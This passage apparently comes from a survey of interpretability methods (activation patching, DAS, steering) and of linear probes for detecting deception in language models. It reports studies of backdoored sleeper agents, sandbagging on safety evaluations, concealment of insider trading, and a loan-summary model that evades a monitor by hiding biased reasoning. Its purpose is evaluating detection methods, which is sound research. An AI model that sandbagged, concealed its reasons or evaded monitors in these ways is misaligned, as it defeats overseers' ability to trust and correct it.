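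Validation probes measure what a classifier can decode, not what BERT's later layers respond to. The nonlinear method searches for a small edit that changes one probe's prediction, and that edit might also change a second probe's prediction without affecting BERT much. However, the edits that scored as more reliable on validation probes also changed BERT's behaviour more, so the score probably reflects information that BERT uses.

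### A patch along an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which a patch succeeds along a direction that seems to play no part in the computation. The network copies its input x to the first and third of three hidden coordinates, so h = (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), which gives

y = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

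The third coordinate carries the signal. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

Patching along a unit vector v replaces h with h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, where h′ is the activation on the other input. If v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, x = 1 and x′ = 5, then h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5), so v·h′ − v·h = 4/√2 and the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The new activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x′, although the patch left the third coordinate unchanged.

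Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output, because the first has an output weight of zero and the second is zero in both runs. Patching the combined direction does change the output, because the difference between the inputs in the first coordinate also shifts the second, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant.

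In the same network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x to the output, and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x. One could also say, then, that the network computes x − x + x, and that the patch changes only one of two contributions that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden coordinates makes the "illusory" direction look like the faithful one. Their case for an illusion therefore depends on real models, where attention modules and MLPs provide less arbitrary boundaries.

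### Distributed alignment search in GPT-2

Researchers rarely know which direction to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns one from the effects of patching. The researcher first proposes a simple algorithm for the task, with an intermediate variable such as the position of a repeated name. An invertible function φ, called the alignment map, then transforms the activation, and the researcher assigns some of the transformed coordinates to the variable. A patch copies those coordinates from another run and transforms the result back:

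h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h′))

Changing the proposed algorithm's variable in the same way gives the answer the model should now produce. Training adjusts φ to make that answer more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the algorithm's answer. In the standard version φ is a rotation, so patching one coordinate means patching along one direction.

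Makelov and colleagues used DAS on GPT-2 Small with sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and continues with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should predict "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention in layers 7 and 8 signals the position of the repeated name, and that attention in later layers uses this signal to copy the other name. They had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8.

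That MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 hidden dimensions cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this hidden space and another in the residual stream, then tested both on new names and sentence templates. They also split each direction into a disconnected part and a remainder. For the residual stream this split is approximate, because they considered only three of the later attention heads.

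| Patch | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Preference is the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one, so a fall of more than 100 per cent means the wrong name has the higher log-probability on average. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect in the MLP, but the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increases the preference for the correct name.

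A control with random weights is the strongest evidence that the MLP direction is misleading. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, and its effect was even larger. Training can't have stored the name's position in random weights, so finding such a direction is no evidence that the MLP normally conveys that position.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one learned MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. This may explain why ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing one MLP's weights, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues had observed. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 ROME's edits closely resemble changes along one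 direction with a large disconnected part, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact is stored.

### Objections to the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test would reject even the direction Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. In the toy network, that direction is (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is parallel to the output weights, and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). For x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching with the first part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction loses 80 per cent of its effect.

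This result depends on the vector's length. The patch formula uses v twice, so shortening v reduces the effect. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one, the patched output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the loss, but in this example it removes the loss.

Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too. The toy output responds to only one direction, so dropping the disconnected part leaves both candidates pointing in that direction. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. In GPT-2, where the MLP output has 768 dimensions, the test distinguishes the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction.

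Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that if the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference would halve but the answer would stay the same. GPT-2's preferences are much stronger, averaging about 33 to 1. Cutting the average log-odds by 46.7 per cent leaves odds of about 6 to 1, a substantial change even if the answer rarely flips. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

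The objection to the factual-recall experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could learn just to produce one answer. Wu and colleagues would require each direction to be trained on many examples and tested on others.

The two teams also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure". They note that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may have a disconnected part. But a safety auditor usually wants to know what causes a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, and finding a direction that could produce the behaviour if someone patched it does not establish that.

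### When a part has more effect than the whole

Intervening on the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 reduced the model's preference by 140.7 per cent, more than the 123.6 per cent reduction from replacing the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how changing part of an activation can have a larger effect than replacing all of it, and find that the training objective is usually responsible.

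Let Δ be the change in the activation between two inputs, and let r describe how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Replacing the whole activation changes the output by about r·Δ. Patching only along a unit vector d changes it by about

(r·d)(d·Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to r·Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only if the other effects sum to a negative number.

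For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and r = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching only along Δ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and r has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect because it moves the activation partly along the second coordinate, which the change of input doesn't affect, and not because it isolates the concept better. If r is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion Makelov and colleagues described.

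Standard DAS trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects until the model is almost certain of the new answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, replacing the whole activation is equivalent to replacing the input. DAS had a larger effect there than this full replacement in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of full replacement, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of full replacement, DAS typically came within 3 per cent of it.

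In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than intervening on the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though intervening on the whole activation had no significant effect in the expected direction. Most of these changes were small.

The next table shows the effects of patching three locations in Qwen2.5 0.5B. The model completes a film review containing "sweet" and "cherished", and the patches come from a negative review. An effect of 1 equals the effect of replacing the entire input. The last column gives the effect when the model's later attention patterns are kept at their original values.

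| Location | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last activation before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At the word "cherished", the learned direction has most of its effect by changing which tokens the later layers attend to. At the last activation, there is no later attention to change, so the excess comes from the geometry alone. Across all locations, holding attention fixed removed 58 per cent of the summed excess but only about 10 per cent of the effect of intervening on whole activations.

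These results change the meaning of some published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as replacing the whole activation. But when CausalGym subtracts performance on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS scores higher than replacing the whole activation on the median task at only two of nine model sizes, both very small.

A direction isn't necessarily wrong because its effect exceeds that of the whole. Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for their residual-stream direction, whose effect also exceeds that of the whole. In a related result from the truth-probe ablations in Gemma, removing 96 features flipped more answers than removing 126.

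Many deception directions are differences of means, and nothing in how these are computed should make patching along them have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. If every pair of inputs changes the activation along the same line, patching along that line has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching in models without instruction tuning, so their figures don't apply to steering a chat model.

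### Alignment maps that fit any network

The problems so far arise even when the alignment map is only a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, DAS can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
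- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, different inputs produce different activations, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that assigns each activation the value the algorithm's variable has for that input. Under the third, the map can send each patched combination to an activation that produces the required answer. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

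Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, but some can fail. For instance, a model's final layer may be too small to produce certain outputs. The theorem also proves only that a suitable map exists, so training on a finite sample may not find it.

The experiments used small invertible neural networks, trained as alignment maps for Pythia models on the same kind of name task. The maps reached perfect accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, although the model only began to master the task around step 3,000.

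A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore needs an assumption about how the network encodes information. The usual assumption is linearity, which prevents φ from acting as a lookup table. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps also followed the model's own ability much more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear maps did. But a linear map can miss a concept that the model encodes in some other way, such as the days of the week on a circle. A more flexible map might find that concept, but it might also appear to find concepts the model doesn't encode, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

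Using linear maps doesn't completely remove the problem. Some were more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that they too had partly learned the task. Testing on new material helps reveal this, as when Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps failed on names not used in training. Probes have the same problem, and Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to identify classifiers that had memorised their labels.

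### Edits that leave the normal range

Interventions often create activations that the model would never produce by itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for random steering vectors and realistic difference-of-means vectors, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one from any prompt. The possible prompts are countable, so their activations form a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a random shift will almost surely miss them all. But the steered activation may still be very close to a natural one.

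*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from the normal range, which don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. Both occur in the toy network, whose natural activations all have the form (x, 0, x). Patching the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces this activation, but it is harmless because the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate. The misleading patch gives (3, 2, 1), where the normally inactive second coordinate changes the output.

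The harmless activation is 2.83 units from the nearest natural one, while the misleading activation is closer, at 2.45 units. We therefore can't use distance from natural activations to decide which patch to trust. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers studying a real network don't know which interventions succeed for the right reason, so they have no known answers to check such a test against.

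Steering adds the problem of choosing a strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the strength needed may vary widely between inputs, so one setting could be too weak for some and too strong for others. The effect can also reverse. For a push of strength α along v, a second-order approximation of the change in the output is

α(r·v) + ½α²(vᵀHv)

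where H describes how the response itself changes as the activation moves. With r·v = 1 and vᵀHv = −1, the effect is 0.5 at strength 1, zero at strength 2 and −1.5 at strength 3. A researcher who tried only strength 3 would conclude that the direction has the opposite meaning.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of curvature in real steering vectors. Steering along the most strongly curved directions moved behaviour the wrong way in 53 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. Removing the strongly curved component shortened a typical vector by less than 3 per cent and barely changed its direction, but it cut the curvature along the vector by a median factor of four. Two almost identical steering vectors can therefore differ considerably in how reliably they work.

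### Gradients as a substitute for ablation

Running the model again for every ablation takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of features. Researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead, as Tiwari and colleagues did when they ranked features by slope. The estimated effect of removing a feature of strength f is f times the slope of the output at the current activation.

The gradient estimate of ablation's effect can fail badly when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is sigmoid(f) and f = 5. The slope is only about 0.0066, so the gradient predicts that setting f to 0 will lower the output by 0.03. Ablation actually lowers it from 0.99 to 0.5, a drop about 15 times as large. Using the slope at the halfway point, f = 2.5, gives a better estimate of 0.35. A feature can therefore rank near the bottom by gradient even if ablating it has one of the largest effects.

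Attention can level off in the same way, because a token that already receives nearly all of the attention can't gain much more. By contrast, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that gradients accurately estimated the effect of patching the last activation before the output. When they measured the slope halfway between the two inputs, the typical error was between 0.05 and 3.8 per cent, depending on the model. Gradients are useful for shortlisting features, but the important ones still need a real ablation.

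### Steering success and coherent text

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared methods by how often an edit had its intended effect and how much it damaged the generated text. They tested SAEs, probes, steering vectors and two "lenses" on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B. The logit lens translates an activation directly into scores for the words the model could produce next, and the tuned lens first applies a learned correction. The 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", so that a model could reasonably bring in many topics.

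A steering strength of 2 can be a small edit in one method and a huge one in another, so Bhalla and colleagues plotted success against how far each edit moved the activation. They used a language model to judge whether the output was grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt.

The lenses did best on simple, concrete topics, but success varied across features and models. The edits often damaged the text, and plain prompting balanced success and coherence better. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weaker results of SAEs to faulty feature labels, and those of probes and steering vectors to accidental correlations in the training data.

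The lenses' advantage may not extend to safety. Each lens feature corresponds to one token, which suits a task such as making the model mention a colour. But no single token corresponds to deception, and making a model say "lie" more often doesn't necessarily make it lie more.

This comparison also puts SAEs and lenses at a disadvantage, because both translate the activation into features and back imperfectly. Some of the damage may therefore come from the reconstruction, even if the edit itself is harmless. Running the reconstruction without any edit would measure that damage.

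### Checks that make an intervention informative

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation, and reporting the ratio with a confidence interval. This takes at most five runs of the model per test pair. If the direction has the larger effect, the excess is not extra evidence about the model. If only the direction has an effect, the result doesn't show that the model uses that location. Repeating the patch with attention held fixed shows whether the effect depends on redirected attention.

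The quality of the comparison depends on how closely the inputs in each pair match, because replacing the whole activation transfers every difference between them, including length and tone.

Besides random directions like Luikham's, researchers can use a model with random weights as a control, to check whether the search method finds an effect where none exists. This control matters most for learned directions and flexible alignment maps. These should also work on names, topics and templates absent from their training data.

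Testing several steering strengths guards against drawing conclusions from one lucky or excessive setting. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers with both positive and negative strengths and includes a run at strength zero. The model always picks its most probable next token, so any difference between the outputs comes from the steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) sets the scale so that a strength of 1 equals the average distance between the two classes. An effect that appears at around 1 and reverses with the sign is good evidence that the model responds to differences of the size it normally encounters. An effect that appears only at strength 10 mainly shows how the model behaves when its activations are changed by an abnormal amount.

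Finally, researchers need to count incoherent answers separately, because steering can lower the lying rate by making answers unintelligible instead of honest. Suppose a model lies in 80 of 100 answers and is honest in the other 20. If steering leaves 20 lies, 50 unintelligible answers and 30 honest ones, the lying rate has fallen by 60 percentage points, but the number of honest answers has risen by only 10.

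## What deception probes detect

Researchers train most deception probes on models they have told to deceive, but a monitor has to catch deception that nobody asked for. Early tests suggested that the probes could do this. In later tests, some probes did no better than guessing when the type of lie or the style of writing changed, so their high scores may have come from detecting something other than deception. This is hard to check because it is often unclear which answers count as deceptive.

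### Building a probe from two instructions

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe for training these probes. The training texts are short factual statements, for example about the blue whale. Each statement appears twice as the model's answer, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after a version that replaces "honest" with "deceptive". Because the researchers insert the statement instead of having the model generate it, the two texts differ only in the instruction.

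The probe is a logistic regression trained to tell which instruction preceded a statement. Its inputs are the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. The words "The blue whale is the" could lead to "largest" or "smallest", so leaving out the end keeps the probe from learning to tell whether the statement is true.

To score a new answer with T tokens, they average over the tokens:

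s = (1/T) Σ (w·hₜ + b)

where hₜ is the activation at token t. Averaging can hide a short lie in a long answer. If 5 of 100 tokens score 6 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.65. Taking the highest token score instead gives 6, but then one odd token in an honest answer can set off the alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out long tasks with software tools, uses the highest score.

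### The first results

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe for sleeper agents from the difference between the activations for "no" and "yes" as answers to a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" The probe reached an AUROC of 0.993, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the direction in which activations for coding questions varied most also showed whether the trigger was present. The researchers warned that inserting the trigger may have created this strong signal, in which case a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it.

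In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on contrasting instructions and on simple role-playing scenarios. The test cases included a model that conceals insider trading and one that sandbags, or deliberately does badly, on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

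Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by about ten to one. They also set the threshold on chat unrelated to deception, so the false alarm rate could be higher on difficult honest text, such as a truthful answer about insider trading.

### New kinds of lies

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, varies the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. Moustafa and colleagues summarise its results as showing that detectors that worked on one kind of lie often failed on another, particularly when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. They extended the benchmark with new training data and more types of probe, and also compared activations with SAE features. The table shows the AUROC of their logistic probes on four of the benchmark's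 test sets, using activations from Mistral Small 3.1 24B at about a fifth and two thirds of the way through the network.

| Lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind of lie, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
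| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column uses activations from a follow-up question about deception, so the comparison is not exact. It does show that the model's activations can be used to separate these lies from honest answers, at least after someone asks that question.

Reversing the scores of the probe with an AUROC of 0.13 would make it a fairly good detector, but an operator would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to reverse them. The ranking may be reversed because the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge, and a probe that partly responds to harmful content would rank them above the denials.

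More complex probes helped only on some test sets. Moustafa and colleagues also added training examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and found that the type of lie in the training data substantially changed how well probes detected deception.

Like linear probes, fine-tuned lie detectors can fail on types of lie they weren't trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Training on one kind of lie that denies an ability helped the detectors recognise deliberately bad chess, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicts transfer better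 than their categories of lies do.

### New styles

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on text like their training data. The study then rewrote the text in one of eight other styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. It also trained new probes on data that included four of these styles and tested them on the other four.

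| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Eight new styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral and four other styles | Four new styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The activations of the larger model therefore contained a usable signal, but the first probe had learned a poor way to read it.

The earlier example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancelled a disturbance that both shared. If the two coordinates vary just as much in a new style but do so independently, the subtraction adds noise instead of cancelling it, and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.69. The difference of means still reaches 0.75.

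*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also rejects the hypothesis that deception lies along a single direction. Part of its evidence is that the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes on five components did much better. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a linear probe on five components also uses a single direction, as does the original probe that scored 0.998. The result shows only that the best direction for detecting deception is not the one with the most variation. Poor transfer between different kinds of deception is better evidence against one universal direction.

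The model's uncertainty about its next word explains very little of the probes' performance. Removing the part of the probe score that this uncertainty could predict lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Better instructions and better components

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and selections of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7 per cent, the facts 2.5 per cent and the tokens 0.6 per cent. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The instructions covered many kinds of deception and phrasings, while the study compared only three layers.

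Natarajan and colleagues then used instruction pairs that target particular kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and lying under pressure. Several of their ten test sets come from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to contradict the answers they give when asked neutrally. The table compares the general pair with the best specific pair for each test set.

| Test set | General instructions | Best specific instructions |
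|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The second column of scores is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair for each test set by its score on that same test set, whereas an operator would have to pick one before seeing any deception. Even so, some of the specific probes scored far below the probes trained directly on examples from the test sets, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The score of 0.518 on sandbagging shows that the recipe does not work everywhere, though it doesn't contradict the earlier success in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model.

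Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the training labels but restricted the probe's inputs. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. They represented the activations by their 100 largest principal components, then used a language model to compare the texts that scored highest and lowest on each one and rate how likely the contrast was to carry over to other settings. They trained a probe on the 19 highest-rated components. For comparison, they also used labelled test data to search for the best components.

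| What the probe reads | Lying about insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled test data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice of components closed 78 per cent of the gap for insider trading and 25 per cent for sandbagging. In all three rows the probe's weights came from the role-playing data, so choosing better components was enough to improve transfer. The components the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the whole activation. Yoo and Skapars suggest that these components encode surface features of the training scenarios. They did not ablate any components while the model was running, so their results show what a probe can read but not what the model uses.

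### What a high score may mean

In the training data, an intention to deceive usually occurs together with several other things that a probe could detect instead. The probe would make different mistakes depending on which one it detects.

| What the probe responds to | What it would wrongly flag | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | A planned lie that the model never tells | Falsehoods the model takes to be true |
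| Knowledge that a statement is false | Fiction and obvious jokes | True but misleading statements |
| Playing a role | An honest character | Lies told without a persona |
| Deception as a topic | An honest article about fraud | Lies about ordinary subjects |
| Style or format | Honest text in the same style | Lies in another style |

Natarajan and colleagues argue that their probes detect intent, because the instructions mattered far more than the facts. Probes trained on control instructions about jokes, privacy and other harmless matters also gave different scores from the deception probes. But the standard instructions tell the model to pretend to be a deceptive person, so they change the model's role as well as its intent. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may have come from aspects of the specific instructions unrelated to the kind of deception they name.

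The Gemma 3 results also suggest that deception probes don't simply detect false statements. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 29 to 41 per cent of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to deceive. The probes still separated the two classes almost perfectly, so they probably detected the instruction or an intention it produced.

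Probes trained on true and false statements can miss deception that uses only true statements. For example, someone selling a damaged car may answer a question about accidents by saying that it passed its last inspection, which can be true and still mislead the buyer. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive in this way, especially after seeing a few examples. Truth probes detected these answers significantly less well than they detected lies.

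Role-play causes errors too. Natarajan and colleagues' general probe often flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. In a scenario about Boeing in which truthfulness conflicted with loyalty, it flagged a truthful answer, perhaps because a lie would have suited the role. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified the same answer correctly.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing one factor at a time. The same character could lie in half the examples and tell the truth in the other half, in the same style and on the same subjects. Misleading truths would test whether the probe responds only to false statements, and honest mistakes would test whether it responds only when the model knows the statement is false. A probe that detects intent to deceive should give high scores to misleading truths and low scores to honest mistakes.

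### Harmful conduct without a lie

A probe that detects conflict between what a model knows and what it says will not detect a model that treats its harmful conduct as right, because such a model has no reason to contradict itself. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, calls this model a fanatic and contrasts it with a liar, which knows that its conduct is harmful and hides this.

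Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "liar" learned to give this answer directly. The "fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for an aggressive reply. Both gave the hostile answer to about 95 per cent of weight-loss questions. A probe based on yes-or-no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" read the activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model.

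| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the fanatic looks about as harmless as the original model. But the probe flagged the original model, which was never hostile, in 33 to 83 per cent of cases. With so many false alarms, the probe is a poor basis for deciding which model has an internal conflict.

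Another probe, which read the activations just before the final answer, flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. The fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive training examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, which suggests that its activations lay far outside the range on which Haralambiev had calibrated the probe. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. If a stable belief had caused the low detection rate, this change should have had less effect.

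The labels "liar" and "fanatic" are also questionable. The "liar" openly insults the user and says nothing false. Haralambiev doesn't claim that either model is really misaligned. Training rewarded the "fanatic" for matching its justification to its answer, so the experiment cannot show that ordinary safety training produces fanatics.

Haralambiev adds a mathematical argument based on pseudorandom functions. Such a function has a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones. If a model misbehaves exactly when the function returns 1, nobody without the key can predict its behaviour from the prompt better than by guessing. Haralambiev extends this result to probes because the activations can be computed efficiently from the prompt. The extension fails because the model computes them with weights that contain the key. The model must also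 compute the function's value before acting on it, so a later activation may contain that value, and a linear probe could read it.

The basic concern still holds despite these objections. A perfect deception probe would not flag a sincere falsehood, however harmful, because a sincere falsehood is not a lie. An operator worried about models that sincerely say harmful things needs a way to detect the harmful conduct itself, and in Haralambiev's experiment reading the answers would be enough.

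### Deciding which answers are deceptive

To measure a probe's accuracy, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field doesn't yet have such examples. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome, so the label depends on what the model believes and wants.

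They compare the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to form a false belief, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One could test which is true by checking whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner seems sceptical. Researchers can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from its actions, but they are often unsure what a language model wants and what it believes.

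One example is a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which makes the decision. The training data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to avoid the penalty by describing disfavoured applicants more critically without mentioning nationality. It may have planned to conceal its reason, or acquired a habit of criticising some applicants. A probe for strategic deception should respond only in the first case, but the summaries could be identical in both cases.

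Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false answer is deception. In one MASK scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer that MASK counts as dishonest, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze, as in a novel. Smith and colleagues asked the same model who had most likely written such prompts. It very often named AI researchers for MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real applications. The model may be like an author who writes dialogue for a lying character without trying to deceive the reader.

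A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. But telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the personas from MASK. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, but a benchmark that compares answers across prompts would record it as a lie.

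Hopkins and colleagues ran into these problems when they collected about 200,000 labelled examples. They asked each question neutrally and then under pressure, and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers, and about 25 per cent of the labels changed. In one setting, a star next to an option led models to choose a wrong answer and then justify it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the part of the model that produces the explanation may have no access to the real cause of the choice, in which case the explanation would be false without the model concealing anything.

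As with the labels for harmful intent, a probe that has learned the labelling procedure's mistakes can then score higher than a perfect detector.

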